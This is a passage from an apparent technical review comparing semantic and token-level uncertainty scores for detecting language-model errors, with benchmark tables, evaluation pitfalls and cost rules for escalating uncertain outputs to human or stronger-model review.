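| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy (Matérn kernel) | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of a matrix of vector similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The best version reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest original score. The encoder improved 120 of 126 results, counting the two original forms of the vector score separately. Of the six exceptions, three were for kernel language entropy on a set of adversarial questions about images, and three were for token entropy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

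The original form of semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in OATML's tests but did much worse in those by Hoche and colleagues, where it scored 0.49 on one set of questions, no better than guessing. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length or form of answers, whereas OATML asked for full sentences. Uneven lengths would cause the wrong splits that the diagnostic tests found. This may explain part of the gap, although the models and questions also differed.

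The results support the claim that the operator matters more than the aggregator, but the choice of cut-off matters nearly as much as the operator. Semantic entropy needs a similarity cut-off above which two answers count as the same, and the paper used 0.5. For the version that counts answers, a cut-off of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.656 and one of 0.7 gave 0.751. That difference is almost as large as the gain from replacing the operator. At 0.7, simple clustering nearly matched the aggregators that use graded similarity, so some of their apparent advantage came from a poorly chosen cut-off.

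Calibration did not always improve when ranking did. Averaged over the six question sets, the calibration error of semantic entropy fell from 0.19 to 0.14, but that of kernel language entropy with the heat kernel stayed at about 0.14 to 0.15. The encoder reduced compute more clearly. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and an entailment model has to read the two answers in each pair together, while the encoder reads each answer once. Comparing the answers took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question instead of 1.1 to 1.2, not counting the time to generate them.

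Hoche and colleagues describe their training set as small and expect more data to help. They trained the encoder on one collection of factual questions, and the tests also used questions with short factual answers. These results are little evidence that the encoder would work on reports or legal advice, where a single answer contains many facts.

### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

The trained encoder also improves a score that needs only one answer. It represents an answer as an average of vectors for the individual tokens, so tokens with longer vectors have more influence. Hoche and colleagues use those lengths as weights when averaging token entropies:

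weighted token entropy = w₁H₁ + … + w_T H_T, where the weights sum to 1

In the bridge answer "It opened in 1932", the token entropies were 1, 1.5, 0 and 1.75 bits. If the year has a weight of 0.7 and each other word 0.1, the weighted score is 1.48 bits. If the model were certain of the year, that score would fall to 0.25 bits, while the plain average would fall only from 1.06 to 0.63 bits.

The researchers checked whether the weights pick out the right tokens in 232 correct trivia answers from Mistral 7B. The token with the largest weight was part of the reference answer in 72% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. This supports the view that token scores work better when read at the right places. Finding those places takes one short encoder pass.

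The mean AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678. Every meaning-based score that used the encoder still did better, but those scores required 20 extra answers. On HotpotQA, AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.699. The weights may suit answers built around a single fact better than answers that depend on several.

### How accurately does software group short answers?

Other researchers consider existing software good enough for short factual answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a language model to group answers by meaning and cites an accuracy of about 94% for this approach. However, that figure comes from *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested an entailment model and used a language model, Claude 4.5, only to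 help check the groups.

Lamb and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 100 factual questions and used an entailment model to group the answers by meaning. Claude checked whether each cluster had a single meaning and whether different clusters had different meanings, and people then reviewed its judgements. Most of the errors involved refusals such as "I am not sure, but...", which the entailment model had split into several clusters. This mistake matters little for escalation, since a refusal probably needs attention anyway.

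The 94% is compatible with the poor results in Hoche and colleagues' diagnostic tests, where the entailment model compared the shortest correct answer with the longest. An entailment model can do well on short answers of similar form but badly when one answer is a name and another is a sentence with extra facts.

Matta and colleagues group responses without comparing them in pairs. Their language model reads one response at a time, along with the short labels of the existing groups, and either picks a label or writes a new one. Every response gets exactly one label, so the groups can't overlap. They instruct the model to label all admissions of ignorance "Unknown". The order of the responses can still matter, because earlier responses determine which labels are available.

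*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on grouping by language models. A person sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning, and the researchers measured how often software agreed with that person on whether two answers belonged together.

| Software | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all had one meaning |
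|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, judging entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The language model was no better than the much smaller entailment model. Software with an agreement of 0.80 can also make a consequential error. If ten answers all mean the same and the software puts one in a separate group, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, which is an agreement of 0.80, and the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits instead of zero.

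GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones have done well on related tasks. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a majority vote of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, agreed with people on 92% of 200 judgements about whether an answer matched a reference. But matching one answer to a reference is easier than sorting ten answers consistently. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and two other models to judge whether answers were equivalent to references. Changing the judge did not alter the ranking of the four models tested, but the paper notes that only human judgements could show which judge is most accurate.

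Grouping can make a score worse. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared a small entailment model with a rule that counts two answers as the same only if their text matches after minor clean-up. On two sets of short factual questions, using the entailment model instead of the rule lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. In an audit of 200 pairs that the model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Gabriel and Wang had already found almost no benefit from grouping answers this short, so even a modest number of wrong merges can outweigh that benefit.

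A developer can find some wrong merges without asking people to sort answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* reports how often a group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not. This check needs questions with known answers, and it misses merges of two different wrong answers.

### Longer outputs

Two long outputs can agree on some points and differ on others, so a single verdict of "same" or "different" loses information. The claim-by-claim method OATML used for biographies suits text made of separate facts, but a chain of reasoning also depends on how its steps connect.

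*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) used GPT-5.6 to judge whether the English and Chinese texts in each of 60 pairs used the same reasoning, giving it the same instructions the human annotators had. The model's agreement with the annotators' consensus was 0.576, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.633. In one pair, both texts answered a multiple-choice question correctly, one by ruling out every other option and the other by identifying the answer directly. GPT-5.6 rated the reasoning the same, although all the annotators rated it substantially different.

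GPT-5.6's verdict would be the useful one for a reviewer who only needs the right option, but it would hide an important difference from a reviewer checking whether the reasoning is sound. The annotators often disagreed about which texts were equivalent even though they applied the same instructions, which also limits how much a better model could help.

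## Which signal finds more errors in direct comparisons?

Researchers have applied both kinds of score to the same outputs and reached different conclusions about which finds more errors. In OATML's 2024 tests, semantic entropy detected errors much better than entropy over strings, but Gabriel and Wang found that first-token confidence did about as well as comparing the meanings of ten samples. The two studies used different models, questions and answer lengths, so they do not settle which kind of score is better.

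### Seven datasets and four models

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen detectors on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. By default, each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.

Their standard version of semantic entropy groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of testing for entailment. The main token-based score, TopK, uses the same ten answers:

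TopK = average token entropy + variance of the answers' mean log-probabilities

The second term measures how much the model's confidence differed from one answer to the next.

The table gives AUROC values for GPT-5.4. The graded score uses the same embeddings as semantic entropy but computes a von Neumann entropy from their similarities instead of forming clusters. CoCoA and Stacked combine token and semantic information.

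| Dataset | Items | Semantic entropy | Graded semantic score | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 200 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 198 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 199 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 200 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
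| Summaries of invented financial texts | 171 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Five-part questions on long documents | 30 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

TopK beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, although the lead on AmbigQA was only 0.007. On four of them, semantic entropy performed close to chance. TopK also led on six of the seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, four of the six text datasets with GPT-5.1, and four of the five usable ones with Llama.

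However, the GPT-5.4 results provide little evidence about token entropy. The researchers requested five candidates for each token, but the interface returned only one. A single candidate has a rescaled probability of 1 and an entropy of zero, so only the variance term contributed to the TopK score. Ten identical answers would have nearly identical log-probabilities, so the variance would be close to zero. With GPT-5.4, TopK is therefore another measure of how much the samples differ, though it can respond to small differences that clustering ignores.

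In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, cutting the number of candidate tokens from five to one lowered TopK's AUROC from 0.735 to 0.621 on finance and law questions, where errors often involve exact names, dates or amounts. The cut made no difference on SQuAD. Even with five candidates, TopK needs ten answers, so it requires no less generation than semantic entropy.

### When every sample falls into one cluster

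Pawar and colleagues found that semantic entropy often failed because all the sampled answers fell into one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA and 99% on the financial summaries, with the other datasets in between.

These shares limit the AUROC that semantic entropy can reach. A wrong answer with a score of zero can at best tie with a right answer, which counts as half. If a share c of the wrong answers have a score of zero, then

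highest possible AUROC = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

The limit is about 0.81 when c is 39% and 0.51 when c is 99%. Changing the threshold cannot make semantic entropy useful on the financial summaries unless the clusters also change.

Token probabilities can still differ between answers in this situation. Pishehvar and colleagues note that a model can be consistently wrong yet give its own words a low probability. Pawar and colleagues found that the median TopK score among single-cluster cases was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on all seven datasets except SQuAD.

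The overlap was large, though. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the single-cluster errors had a lower TopK score than the median right answer. An uninformative score would put about half below that median. TopK was therefore clearly informative on some datasets and useless or misleading on others.

Samples can fall into a single cluster even if the model did not repeat the same error, because embeddings can be nearly the same for texts that differ in one crucial fact, as Hoche and colleagues showed. One wrong answer in the finance set changed only the year in "December 15, 2022", and a wrong digit on a cheque is an equally small change to the text. If some samples had the right year and others the wrong one, the software could have put them all in one cluster. The financial summaries are especially prone to this problem because the researchers wrote prompts asking for source texts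 with similar names and figures.

The graded score gives some support to this explanation. Removing the clustering step raised the AUROC from the same GPT-5.4 embeddings from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques. But with GPT-4.1-mini, the graded score reached only 0.468 and 0.581 on these datasets. The comparison shows that one way of clustering answers often fails, but it doesn't show that meaning-based scores lose to token scores in general.

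### Combining the two signals

If the two kinds of score miss different errors, a detector that uses both should find more. Pawar and colleagues tested three ways of combining them:

- CoCoA multiplies the surprisal of the model's main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the sampled ones. It needs no labelled examples to compute the score.
- Gated uses a semantic score if the answers form several clusters. If they form only one, it uses a classifier trained on token features.
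- Stacked trains one classifier on both token and semantic features and applies it to every question.

Each design has a drawback. CoCoA's multiplication lets close agreement among the samples cancel a high surprisal. Gated puts entropies and estimated probabilities into one ranking, although their scales are not comparable. Stacked needs labelled answers, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of question, so its results do not show how well it would do on a new task.

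Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of the 26 comparisons across models and datasets, followed by CoCoA with seven, TopK with five and Gated with three. Purely semantic scores led once. Stacked was also within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20 comparisons, but this counts the best of its three versions each time, and a developer could not know in advance which version that would be.

For escalation, the results at low false-positive rates matter more than the average over all thresholds. When at most 1% to 3% of correct answers could go to review, TopK caught the most errors on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on SQuAD and the finance questions, and Gated on the cheques. Allowing more false positives, from 5% to 15%, greatly increased the share of errors caught on some datasets but barely helped on the financial summaries.

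Most of these rankings are uncertain because the datasets are small. On every dataset, the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. TopK and semantic entropy are clearly separated on the finance and law questions, where their 95% intervals with GPT-4.1-mini were 0.66–0.81 and 0.42–0.59, respectively. On the other six datasets, their intervals overlap or touch. Results also changed when GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions again, with TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries falling from 0.61 to 0.31.

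### A wider range of tasks

*OpenHalDet* is a broader comparison, with 17 datasets, 16 detectors and four main models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the detectors score the same answers, and those that need samples use the same five. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

| Task | Perplexity | Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA |
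|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Summarising | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Science problems | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Writing code | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Using software tools | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

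Entropy over strings beat semantic entropy on every task, the reverse of OATML's result. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, beat it on every task except code. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity won on six of the eight tasks.

One likely reason is that researchers developed semantic entropy for sentences, while many of these outputs are programs, tool calls or worked solutions. An entailment model has to decide whether two such outputs mean the same thing, and its training may not help much with that. Five samples also give a coarser estimate than the ten used in OATML's tests.

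Some of the Qwen results need checking. For Qwen3 8B, the AUROCs of perplexity and string entropy, expressed as percentages, match to two decimal places on four of the eight tasks, even though perplexity is computed from a single answer and string entropy from multiple samples. This looks more like an error in the table than a coincidence.

No family of detectors performed best in every comparison. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.665 for methods that use probabilities, 0.661 for those that use only text and 0.659 for those that read internal states. Scores within the last family varied much more, from 0.57 to 0.75, so access to a model's internals helps only if the detector uses it well.

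### Finding the wrong detail in a long answer

A reviewer of a long answer needs to know which details to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored individual names, dates and citations in long answers. For token entropy, the score of each detail was the highest value among its tokens. They compared it with a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text and with a linear probe trained on labelled details. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B:

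| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Token entropy and semantic entropy found errors about equally well in long factual answers, and token entropy did slightly better on trivia. Semantic entropy did better on mathematics, where the token entropy score was the maximum over the whole solution. That maximum can come from a word such as "however", which doesn't affect whether the result is right. The pattern was the same for a smaller Llama model.

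Signals with similar AUROCs can catch different numbers of errors at a strict threshold. At a 10% false-positive rate on the long factual answers, semantic entropy caught 39% of the invented details and token entropy caught 30%. The best probes, which also modify the model slightly, caught about 70%. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. In a test, this labelling process found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

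Token scores did much worse in a second study. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941". Of these units, 15% are wrong. Token entropy and token log-probability, calculated from Llama 3 8B's probabilities, both had an AUROC of only 0.57.

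At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, token entropy caught 86% of the wrong units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were wrong, compared with 15% for units flagged at random. Yeh and colleagues found that token scores often flag correct names and other informative words.

The scores also pointed to the wrong parts of sentences. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. But the models were least confident at the start and grew overconfident towards the end. Log-probability therefore caused more false alarms early in a sentence and missed more errors later.

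The best score, Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and adds uncertainty from earlier words that the model attends to. For example, if a sentence names the wrong club, later details about that club also become suspect. Part of the gain probably comes from the labels, which count words such as "he" and "on" as correct. Ignoring these words raises AUROC without helping to distinguish true names from false ones, and Focus still raised many false alarms on names.

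The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.71. Obeso and colleagues scored only checkable details and used probabilities from the model that wrote them. Yeh and colleagues tested 17 models on biographies written by ChatGPT, so the probabilities measure how likely the text was under a model that did not write it. They could not include semantic entropy because it does not give each unit a score. On the same dataset, *Enoki* (2026), which extracts facts from the text and then verifies them, reached an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2, prompted to find the errors, reached 0.78, no better than Focus with an 8-billion-parameter model.

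### Why the rankings change between papers

Every AUROC depends on a decision about which answers are right. To decide this, many papers have used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference, in the same order. If the reference is "Canberra" and a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a common form of ROUGE-L gives 0.29. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) requires at least 0.5, so it could count this correct answer as an error.

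Marking of this kind penalises long answers, which makes any score that depends on length look better or worse than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that replacing ROUGE with a language model as judge lowered the measured performance of perplexity by up to 45.9%. Answer length alone often did as well as more complex detectors.

Length can also be a real sign of error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, one model's error rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest fifth. Pawar and colleagues found that length was the strongest feature on SQuAD, where correct answers are usually short, but they warn that this result may reflect the format of the task. A detector should therefore at least beat a rule that escalates answers by length.

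A language model that judges answers also makes mistakes. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out the effect of a judge that reverses each verdict at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If half the answers are right and each correctness label has a 10% chance of being reversed, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same on a large enough sample. Systematic labeling mistakes are worse because they can change the order. For example, a judge that tends to reject long answers can do so because some uncertainty scores depend on length more than others.

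To see how much this matters, Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the way of marking answers that most favoured each score. The table shows how often each score ranked in the top three on question-answering datasets, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the marking that most favoured that score.

| Score | Average of several judges | Most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
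| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

A researcher could therefore make G-NLL look better or worse than semantic entropy without changing any answers. Three of the paper's authors had proposed G-NLL as an uncertainty measure, so the criticism also applies to their own work. The paper recommends averaging results from several judges and prompts. With one judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved that deviation.

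*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that rankings stayed stable when the judge model changed. This is compatible with the result from Ielanskyi and colleagues, who found the sharpest disagreement between language-model judges and word-overlap measures such as ROUGE. Changing from one capable judge to another may matter much less than changing from ROUGE to a judge.

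The direction of a score can cause a different kind of error. In *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi (2026) tried to explain why reported AUROCs for token scores on mathematics range from 0.55 to above 0.80. Chi compared 64 solutions to each problem and at first let the direction of each score vary by problem, so high entropy could count as a sign of error on one problem and of correctness on another. Under this setup, final-token entropy had a median AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on hard problems.

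That figure is inflated because the evaluation uses the correct answers to pick the direction. Even random labels gave an AUROC of about 0.58 to 0.60 under this procedure. When Chi fixed one direction using other problems, as a developer would have to, the AUROC of final-token entropy fell to 0.47–0.48.

The same problem may affect *OpenHalDet*. Its main results contain more than 500 AUROC values, many of them just above 0.5 and none below. Detectors that perform close to chance should sometimes score below 0.5. The pattern would make sense if the software reversed any AUROC below 0.5, although the paper defines higher detector scores as higher risk throughout.

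Results also depend on which answers a test compares. Chi found that ranking solutions from all problems together, instead of within each problem, changed AUROCs by 0.04 to 0.18. Chi prefers comparisons within a problem because a score might otherwise succeed by detecting hard problems. Those comparisons are the right test for choosing the best of several solutions. But an escalation rule has to compare answers to different questions, so detecting hard questions would be useful. When solutions from all problems were ranked together, final-token entropy had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57 for the two models.

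Sampling settings can change the result even when the model and questions stay the same. In Pawar and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered Stacked's average AUROC on AmbigQA from 0.70 to 0.46 and raised it on HotpotQA from 0.63 to 0.71. Testing on only one of these datasets at one temperature could therefore make the method look effective or no better than chance.

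Some tasks can be graded without a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems that come with automatic tests, and writing tasks with requirements that software can check exactly. They ranked the scores with Elo ratings, as used in chess, treating each combination of model and dataset as a game. No score was best across all the tasks. G-NLL did well on code, where outputs are long, and simple scores were often competitive outside question answering.

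## What happens when uncertainty triggers a review

The last disputed point is whether acting on an uncertainty score helps. That depends on how much harm errors do, how much effort reviews take, and whether the reviewer corrects the errors.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer corrects every error. Accepting the output then costs pL on average and reviewing it costs c, so a review is worthwhile when

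p > c / L

If a review costs $5, the escalation threshold is 1% for an error that costs $500 and 50% for an error that costs $10. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that only this threshold minimises expected cost, provided the estimated error probabilities are calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost. If a system underestimates every error probability by 5 percentage points, a rule meant to escalate outputs with more than a 1% chance of error will escalate only those with more than a 6% chance.

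A developer has to use labelled outputs to measure how often outputs with a given token entropy are wrong, because entropy alone does not give the probability of error. An entropy of 1.5 bits could go with a 2% chance of error in one system and a 40% chance in another. The measured error rate may not hold for a different model or task.

Entropy also contains no information about L. Suppose one answer is 2% likely to be wrong and an error would cost $500, while another is 40% likely to be wrong and an error would cost $10. The expected losses are $10 and $4, so a $5 review is worthwhile only for the first answer. A rule that escalates only the more uncertain answer would review only the second.

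Costs also determine whether a detector is useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector catches half of them while flagging 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer receives 120 outputs, 25 wrong and 95 correct, and the other 25 wrong outputs go through unreviewed. The table shows the total cost of reviews, at $5 each, and uncorrected errors.

| Policy | Errors cost $10 | Errors cost $100 | Errors cost $500 |
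|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $500 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Review the 120 flagged outputs | $850 | $3,100 | $13,100 |
| Review everything | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The detector is the cheapest option only if an error costs between $24 and $176. Below $24, finding each error costs more than the error itself would have. Above $176, the outputs that the detector passes are too risky to accept. About 2.8% of them are wrong, while the threshold for a $500 error is 1%. A different threshold on the same score would change this range, but a weak detector will always be least useful where errors are very expensive.

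Reviewers also make mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the rule for a reviewer who gives the right answer with probability q. A review then costs c plus an average of (1 − q)L for the reviewer's own errors, so escalation is worthwhile when

p > (1 − q) + c / L

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the threshold for a $500 error rises from 1% to 11%. This calculation assumes the reviewer is equally reliable on every output, which is unlikely if the outputs that reach review are the hard ones.

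### Passing an agent's decisions to a stronger model

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, so one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, pair a small model with a larger, more expensive one. At each step:

1. The small model writes out its reasoning about the situation.
2. It chooses an action, which must be exactly one of the available commands.
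3. The system computes a token-level score for the action.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's.

To decide where to measure uncertainty, the researchers ran an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of the 2,411 steps as useful and 856 as mistakes, such as searching the same room again. The table shows how well uncertainty scores for the action and for the reasoning identified the mistakes, measured by AUROC.

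| Score | Action | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |

The drop in mean token entropy fits the wording argument. An action has only one permitted wording, so H(string given meaning) is close to zero and the entropy reflects uncertainty about what to do. The reasoning is free text, so its entropy also reflects how the model phrases each point and which points it mentions. Semantic entropy scored 0.665 on actions, lower than all three token scores. Actions have no variation in wording to remove, so sampling several of them gives only a rough estimate of probabilities already available from the tokens.

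Sequence probability fits less well, since it performed nearly as well on reasoning as on actions. Longer reasoning looks more uncertain by this measure, and a stuck agent may write more.

Piatrashyn and colleagues then used the scores to decide when to call the large model, and compared this with calling it at random about equally often. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-5.2 as the large model. MiniGrid is a puzzle in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

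| System | ALFWorld (400 tasks) | MiniGrid (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Random deferral | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Deferral based on perplexity | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the system matched GPT-5.2 while deferring about 15% of decisions. The model calls cost about $16, compared with $9 for the small model alone and about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. But random deferral produced about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from having a better model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones. Deferring based on perplexity beat random deferral by 3.8 percentage points, only about 1.3 times the combined standard deviation of the two results.

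On MiniGrid, deferral based on mean token entropy had the same 93.0% success rate as random deferral, but used 765 calls to GPT-5.2 rather than 892. Deferral based on perplexity used 697. The uncertainty scores therefore saved some calls even where they barely raised the success rate.

In ALFWorld, most of the calls came late in a task, because the small model became more uncertain as it went further down a wrong path. A trigger that fires then may be reacting to the consequences of a mistake made many steps earlier.

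The number of calls to the large model was also hard to predict. The researchers used runs in which the small model acted alone to set a threshold that would average five calls per task, but in the ALFWorld test, perplexity triggered about 3.6. They explain that each intervention by the large model changes the situations the small model faces next, and so changes its scores. A team that estimates its reviewers' workload from a trial without reviews could be wrong for the same reason.

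### Escalating before an answer is finished

Escalation can also happen partway through an answer, which saves the cost of finishing a bad one. Shaikh treats each token's entropy as evidence about whether the answer will succeed, and learns from labelled examples how strong that evidence is. If the signals are independent, the update is

log-odds of success = starting log-odds + Σ log [P(signal | success) / P(signal | failure)]

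Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks, so its odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If it then produces a sequence of token entropies that is twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, which is a 43% probability of success. The system escalates the answer if this probability falls below a threshold. High entropy lowers the estimate only to the extent that it was associated with failure in the training data.

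The test used 257 short programming tasks with automatic checks. A Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters answered first, and one with 7 billion took over when needed. Instead of using the formula above, Shaikh fitted a logistic regression to running averages of token entropy, log-probability and the gap between the top two tokens. By the end of an answer, the regression's estimate had an AUROC of 0.758.

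Entropy at a single point was much less reliable. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones early on, but the gap closed between about 25% and 55% of the way through, and briefly reversed. The running estimate did not get worse over this stretch, because it kept the evidence from earlier tokens.

The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating 37% of tasks raised accuracy to 74.7%, with escalation happening on average 29% of the way through the answer. Escalating the same share of tasks at random would have given about 69%, and escalating exactly the tasks the small model failed would have given 83.3%. The uncertainty signal achieved a little over a third of the possible gain over random selection.

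With early stopping, the two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone, while a rule that waited for complete answers needed 41% more to reach about the same accuracy. These figures count tokens from both models equally, although each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation.

The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. It was right on 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those 97, so using the overall figure in the cost rule would overstate the value of escalation.

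A simulation in the same paper included wrong answers that look confident, as consistent errors do. When 30% of failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A developer who tracked only the escalation rate might conclude that the system had improved.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

A developer could ask the model whether to act or pass the decision to a person, instead of setting a threshold on a score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including hotel cancellations, loan approvals and the moderation of online comments. Each model read a case and a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule had been on similar cases. It then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The experiment did not use token entropy.

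The researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time at a stated accuracy of 53%, Qwen3.5-9B at 56% and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%. Under the cost rule, GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it were about twelve times as bad. Neither model size nor family predicted these thresholds. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's.

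Without the statement about accuracy, the models had to estimate it themselves. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often the models escalated. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loan cases and up to 27 points too high on comments.

The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. Given that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being correct. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this rule.

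| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised this score to nearly 100%, including on a type of decision that was not in the training data. When the researchers removed the statement about accuracy, the same model invented accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. Training can thus teach a model to apply the cost rule, but the model still needs a reliable error probability.

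### Keeping errors below a target

Some developers limit the share of errors they will accept instead of assigning a penalty to each error. They might want no more than 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, and choose a threshold that meets this target on labelled examples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such thresholds also meet the target on new questions.

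The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions, covering trivia, biomedical research and medical exams. For each target error rate from 5% to 30%, they chose the loosest threshold that met the target on 150 questions, then measured the actual error rate on another 150. They also tested adding a probe trained on labelled answers. The table shows the average gap between target and actual error rates, in percentage points, over the four models.

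| Score | Trivia | Biomedical | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token surprisal | 18.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
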